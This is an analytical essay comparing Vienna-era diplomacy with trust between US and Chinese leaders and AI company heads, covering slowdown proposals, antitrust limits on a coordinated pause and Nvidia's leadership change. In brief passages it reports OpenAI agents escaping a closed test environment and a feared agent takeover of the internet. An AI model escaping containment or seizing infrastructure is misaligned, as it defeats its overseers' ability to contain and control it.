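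The scientists in the unofficial channel have known one another's work for decades and can speak more freely than diplomats, though this is probably less true of the Chinese participants. Trust may therefore be highest in this channel. Its members can work out what an agreement might contain, but they cannot commit anyone to it.

Other unofficial meetings are more ceremonial. On 12 November the Chinese Communist Party's International Department hosted Americans from politics and business in Beijing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) mentions strategic stability and mutual benefit but not AI.

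### Tenure, discretion and power to bind

Castlereagh could make policy at Vienna partly because letters from London took so long to reach him. Trump can correct Bessent within minutes. Today's ministers therefore have less discretion than Castlereagh had and are closer to Nesselrode under Nicholas I, while the presidents have far more freedom.

| | Time in office | Freedom to decide | Power to bind |
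|---|---|---|---|
| **Trump** | Until January 2029 | Directs the departments, but faces a Democratic Congress from January 2027 | A successor can drop his agreements; a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate |
| **Xi** | No fixed limit; a party congress is due in 2027 | Very wide | Party and state, for as long as he leads them |
| **Bessent** | As long as Trump wants him | Negotiates, but does not control chip exports | Only through Trump |
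| **He Lifeng** | Past the usual retirement age by the 2027 congress | Works within instructions | Only through Xi |
| **Unofficial experts** | Often decades | Fairly free to explore ideas | None |

Trump's remark in Shenzhen about who was in charge is more accurate than he may have intended. If relations are safe because of two particular men, that safety will last about two years, since the American constitution bars Trump from another term. Bessent and He, who know the issues best, may leave sooner.

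A promise that a leader can make alone is less binding because he can also withdraw it alone. Trump can order his departments to staff the AI incident channel, and he or his successor can order them to stop answering it. Xi seems the more reliable partner because of his longer tenure, but nobody in China can publicly hold him to his word.

### What remains for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend. The two leaders have to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and with the trade truce that runs out in January.

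Nothing specific on AI seems to be settled. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the summit's themes, but the two governments have not announced any new agreement for the presidents to approve. In July, sources were already describing the summit as a setting for the two presidents' meeting, with a reduced agenda for everyone else (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026).

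### A new concert in Shenzhen?

In Shenzhen, Xi also hosted the first face-to-face meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents. He, Trump and Vladimir Putin ended it by calling for world peace and fewer nuclear weapons, and commentators began comparing it with past great-power meetings.

The best-known modern proposal for a concert predates the meeting. In *The New Concert of Powers* (2021), the American foreign policy scholars Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan argued that the Concert of Europe had kept the peace because it included all the major powers, whatever their form of government, and worked informally. They proposed a standing group of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. It would have a permanent headquarters and favour existing borders. Such a body could let rivals talk continuously without first agreeing on values. This is attractive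 to anyone worried about AI, because the countries that build the most advanced systems do not agree on values.

By that standard, Shenzhen was not a concert. Three of the six proposed members were missing, and Russia has been changing Ukraine's borders by force since 2014. The meeting looks more like the arrangement political scientist Stacie Goddard described in *The Rise and Fall of Great-Power Competition* (2025), in which Trump seeks to manage the world with other strong leaders. In *Yalta this is not* (2026), published by the British institute Chatham House, Maddox calls the meeting China's show and America's loss, and judges that it offered little for American interests and brought risk for Ukraine.

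Clemens (2026), in *Will Shenzhen's 'League of Three Emperors' Last?*, doubts that friendship can hold the three presidents together. He lists earlier pacts between strong rulers, from Napoleon's agreement with Alexander at Tilsit to Stalin's with Hitler. His best example on personal ties is the League of the Three Emperors, which joined Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary from 1873 to 1887. The German and Russian emperors of the next generation were cousins who wrote to each other as "Willy" and "Nicky", and they went to war in 1914.

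Clemens is right that such friendships do not override interests, but one of his examples, the Holy Alliance, fits that argument poorly because it lasted so long. Its monarchs signed in 1815, and by his own account their unity held until the Crimean War, about forty years later. They feared revolution and another general war, and that fear persisted after Alexander, Francis and Frederick William died. Trump, Xi and Putin share no obvious fear as strong. Washington and Beijing may be developing one about AI, but Russia is not part of their dialogue.

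## Trust and distrust among the leaders of AI companies

The people who build the AI systems that Trump and Xi discuss have known one another much longer than the two presidents have, but this has not been enough to make them trust one another. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, spent about four years at OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015.

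### A small world of former colleagues

| | Earlier work | Later company | Former colleagues who became rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demis Hassabis** | Co-founded DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Suleyman |
| **Mustafa Suleyman** | Co-founded DeepMind | Inflection, then Microsoft | Hassabis |
| **Sam Altman** | Co-founded OpenAI | OpenAI | Musk, Sutskever, Amodei |
| **Elon Musk** | Co-founded OpenAI | xAI, now SpaceXAI | Altman, Sutskever, Amodei |
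| **Ilya Sutskever** | Google; co-founded OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | Altman, Musk, Amodei |
| **Dario Amodei** | Baidu, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic | Altman, Musk, Sutskever |

Researchers at AI companies change employers as readily as the noblemen of 1814 did. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote a paper on training AI from human preferences. Their co-author Jan Leike has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

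They also share a vocabulary that includes "alignment", "the frontier" and "recursive self-improvement" (AI that designs its own successor). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman replied within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Neither man said how fast was too fast, so the common phrase showed that they understood each other's worry but not that they would accept the same limit.

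The company leaders mostly meet at events organized by others. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman posed for the same group photograph at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Altman and Hassabis have appeared with Trump at the G7. This is little contact compared with the months that the ministers spent together at allied headquarters.

The larger difference is that Castlereagh and Metternich met as representatives of two states that needed each other, while Amodei and Altman were colleagues at OpenAI until Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, a rival company.

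### Departures and lawsuits

Three of the four leading American developers exist partly because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, to control the most powerful AI. Amodei and several senior colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023.

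The profile *Dario Amodei* connects his departure from OpenAI with concern about the gap between what AI developers said about safety and what they did, which is roughly Anthropic's side of the story. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to take people you trust and pursue your own. Trust within a small group can help people start a new competitor as well as reach an agreement. Anthropic's founders evidently trusted one another a great deal, which made it easier for them to leave together.

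Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over the company's move away from its original purpose as a non-profit. A jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk's xAI had also accused OpenAI of inducing one of its engineers to steal trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed that case for the second time in June (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, according to Stanciuc (*OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026).

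Another possible sign of distrust came at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, when the Indian prime minister had the executives beside him join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, did not. Altman said afterwards that he had been confused, so this may mean little. Amodei's view of his industry is better evidence. In January he wrote that after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and he was including his own company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage.

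### What the companies have done together

The same people have nevertheless cooperated, mostly when they had to give up little to do so. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The two companies evidently kept this work separate from a business dispute. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to its model Claude for breaking the terms of use, but left access open for safety testing.

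In 2026 the proposals became more ambitious. In June Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

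On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis supported the idea the same day.

Musk and Altman had been on opposite sides of a trial four months earlier, so personal trust can hardly explain their agreement. A common danger explains it better. Napoleon's escape from Elba reconciled Metternich and Tsar Alexander in much the same way. Commercial interest may have helped too. Anthropic buys a great deal of data-centre capacity from Musk, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. Parekh (2026) notes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that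 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them, had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

AI companies can endorse a slowdown much more easily than they can carry one out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no company can slow down alone. But Anthropic offered in June to stop if the others did, which fits an assurance problem better than a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two the companies face.

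Even an assurance problem gets harder with more players. Suppose a company is better off holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that every rival will do the same. If it is 90 per cent sure of each of three rivals, and their decisions are independent, it is 73 per cent sure of all three. Adding a Chinese company in which it has the same confidence lowers the figure to 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds it needs.

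Amodei's most practical proposal would raise those figures without requiring the leaders to like one another. Each company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could watch its safety practices from inside. Anthropic committed to this at once. Altman called it a great idea and promised that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Resident inspectors at Soviet and American missile plants did a similar job. But an evaluator at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI only if he is free to report what he finds.

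### Why a private understanding could be illegal

An American chief executive who reaches a quiet understanding with a competitor risks a lawsuit, whereas a foreign minister who did so with a counterpart at the time of the Vienna settlement risked a reprimand from his cabinet. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

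*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. AI companies that agree to a slowdown by promising one another to stop developing and releasing products may be making that kind of agreement.

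Arguing that an agreement promotes safety might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who need not follow the federal government's lead.

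The risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. The table follows Felstead's discussion, except for the last column, which applies the idea of personal trust.

| | How it works | Antitrust risk | What each company must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pause** | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | That its rivals will stop and stay stopped |
| **Common auditor** | Each company signs separately with an auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate, since one company's failed test halts the others | That the auditor is competent and sees everything |
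| **Formal agreement** | The companies promise one another to stop, with notice, checks and penalties | High | Least, if the checks work |

The features that would make a pause believable are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. If AI companies wrote down terms as exact as the troop numbers in the Treaty of Chaumont, a future plaintiff could use them in court.

An informal agreement that rests on a gentleman's word can also break the law. From 1907 Elbert Gary, the chairman of US Steel, gave dinners at which rival steelmakers discussed their prices and relied on one another's honour to keep them steady. The government later cited the dinners in its case for breaking up US Steel.

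### The waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, and that it would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

They may both be right, about different things. A company can admit evaluators, publish test results or delay its own model without promising its competitors anything. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller agrees that there is more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But a common limit on the pace of progress, which Amodei also wants, is much closer to an agreement on output, so his caution about it seems justified.

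*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in a federal court in California six days after the essay, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public exchange of 12 September, and that this would make subscriptions worth less. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

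American courts require more than similar behaviour to prove a conspiracy, and four executives who praise the same essay in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything, so the complaint may well fail. It could still discourage the executives from talking. In Mitzen's account, joint public promises helped to hold the Concert together, but a joint promise by AI companies could be used as evidence in court.

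Washington has given AI companies little encouragement in seeking an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

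Specialists are less hostile, but most do not want an exemption either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. The most common answer was that it needs no exemption but that guidance from the authorities would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan. One expert said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred that the government regulate AI directly, arguing that the leading developers had already shown they were not driven by safety.

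Direct regulation would also deal with the legal problem most cleanly. As Felstead points out, companies that stop because a statute orders them to are not conspiring. They would not have to trust one another's promises either, though they would have to trust the government to enforce the statute on every company.

### What a chief executive can promise

Even if the law allowed it and Altman gave Amodei his word over dinner, OpenAI might not keep that promise. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. A rival relying on him that month would have had to work out whether the company's promises came from Altman, the board or the employees.

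The other leaders have different degrees of control over their companies. Musk controls his, so he can commit it more freely than anyone else, but he can also change his mind more freely. Hassabis lacks that power because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. His support for a slowdown is a little like Hardenberg's support for resisting Russia, which ended when his king overruled him.

Investors matter more as AI companies raise more money. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, suggested a slowdown days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh safety against profit. OpenAI has said it will not go public this year while its safety work continues. Neither company has yet had to justify to ordinary shareholders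 a decision to give up a lead.

No chief executive can bind a government. In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks. In September Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". His administration could create problems for a company that slowed down enough to help China catch up.

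The companies' record so far fits these limits. OpenAI paused training that autumn because its own agents had escaped from a closed test environment, not because it had promised Anthropic anything.

### American and Chinese company leaders

American companies would also have to think about China, where their leaders have much weaker personal ties. Amodei began his career in the industry at the Californian laboratory of Baidu, a Chinese company, but this has not made him trustful. Anthropic wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, and in his September essay Amodei treats Chinese cooperation as hard to get. But he thinks some agreement between governments is possible, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

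The heads of the leading American and Chinese developers do not publicize any regular meetings with each other. Their companies have occasionally signed the same document. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others in promising to publish safety frameworks. The companies made that promise to the public and the host governments, so it did not require a private understanding among their leaders.

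Huang, whose interest was commercial, had the best-known contacts. On visits to Beijing in 2025 he reportedly met Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and appeared in public with other Chinese technology executives. He travelled on Air Force One, attended a welcome ceremony with Trump and Xi, and successfully lobbied Trump for looser limits on chip sales to China. No other company leader had comparable access to both sides.

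### Huang's resignation from Nvidia

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Huang had apologised to his employees for being unfaithful to his wife, and that Nvidia had opened an inquiry into whether he had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". Trump said the FBI was looking into the matter.

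The New York Times had reported in October that American intelligence agencies believed a businesswoman close to Huang was passing information to Beijing. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking export laws, and the Chinese government calls the spying allegation unsubstantiated. Singapore investigated the woman and found too little evidence that she had committed a crime, but barred her from returning. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets.

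Public evidence therefore does not establish that she was a spy, or that Huang told her anything he should not have. The allegation also may not have been the only reason he resigned. The evening before his resignation, the Times reported that he had had a separate affair with an executive who worked under him. The Associated Press could not independently confirm that report (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises US security concerns*, 2026). Nvidia mentioned neither relationship in its announcement.

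Still, the case suggests how much a leader and his company can lose over a private tie across this rivalry, even when nobody has proved that the tie did harm. Metternich kept his office through eight years of letters to the Russian ambassador's wife, in a city where salon guests routinely spied on one another, but Huang lost the company he had led for 33 years within two weeks of the first report. Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent when the market opened that day, though they closed only about 4 per cent down.

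The scandal may also harm policies that Huang supported. Some analysts expect it to strengthen the case in Washington for stricter export controls. The Commerce Department announced its new chip rule four days after Huang left, but officials must have been drafting it for much longer. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, does not inherit his personal connections. When Trump suggested a permanent successor, he named Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, whom he already knew.

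Huang's affair was not a back channel, and nothing suggests it served any diplomatic purpose. But an outsider could not easily tell the two apart, because secrecy protects a frank conversation and an intelligence operation equally well, and this is a problem for anyone who wants such a channel. An American executive who hoped to compare notes on a dangerous model with a Chinese counterpart would now be wise to tell the US government first. The Chinese executive would presumably assume that he had, and would speak more carefully as a result.
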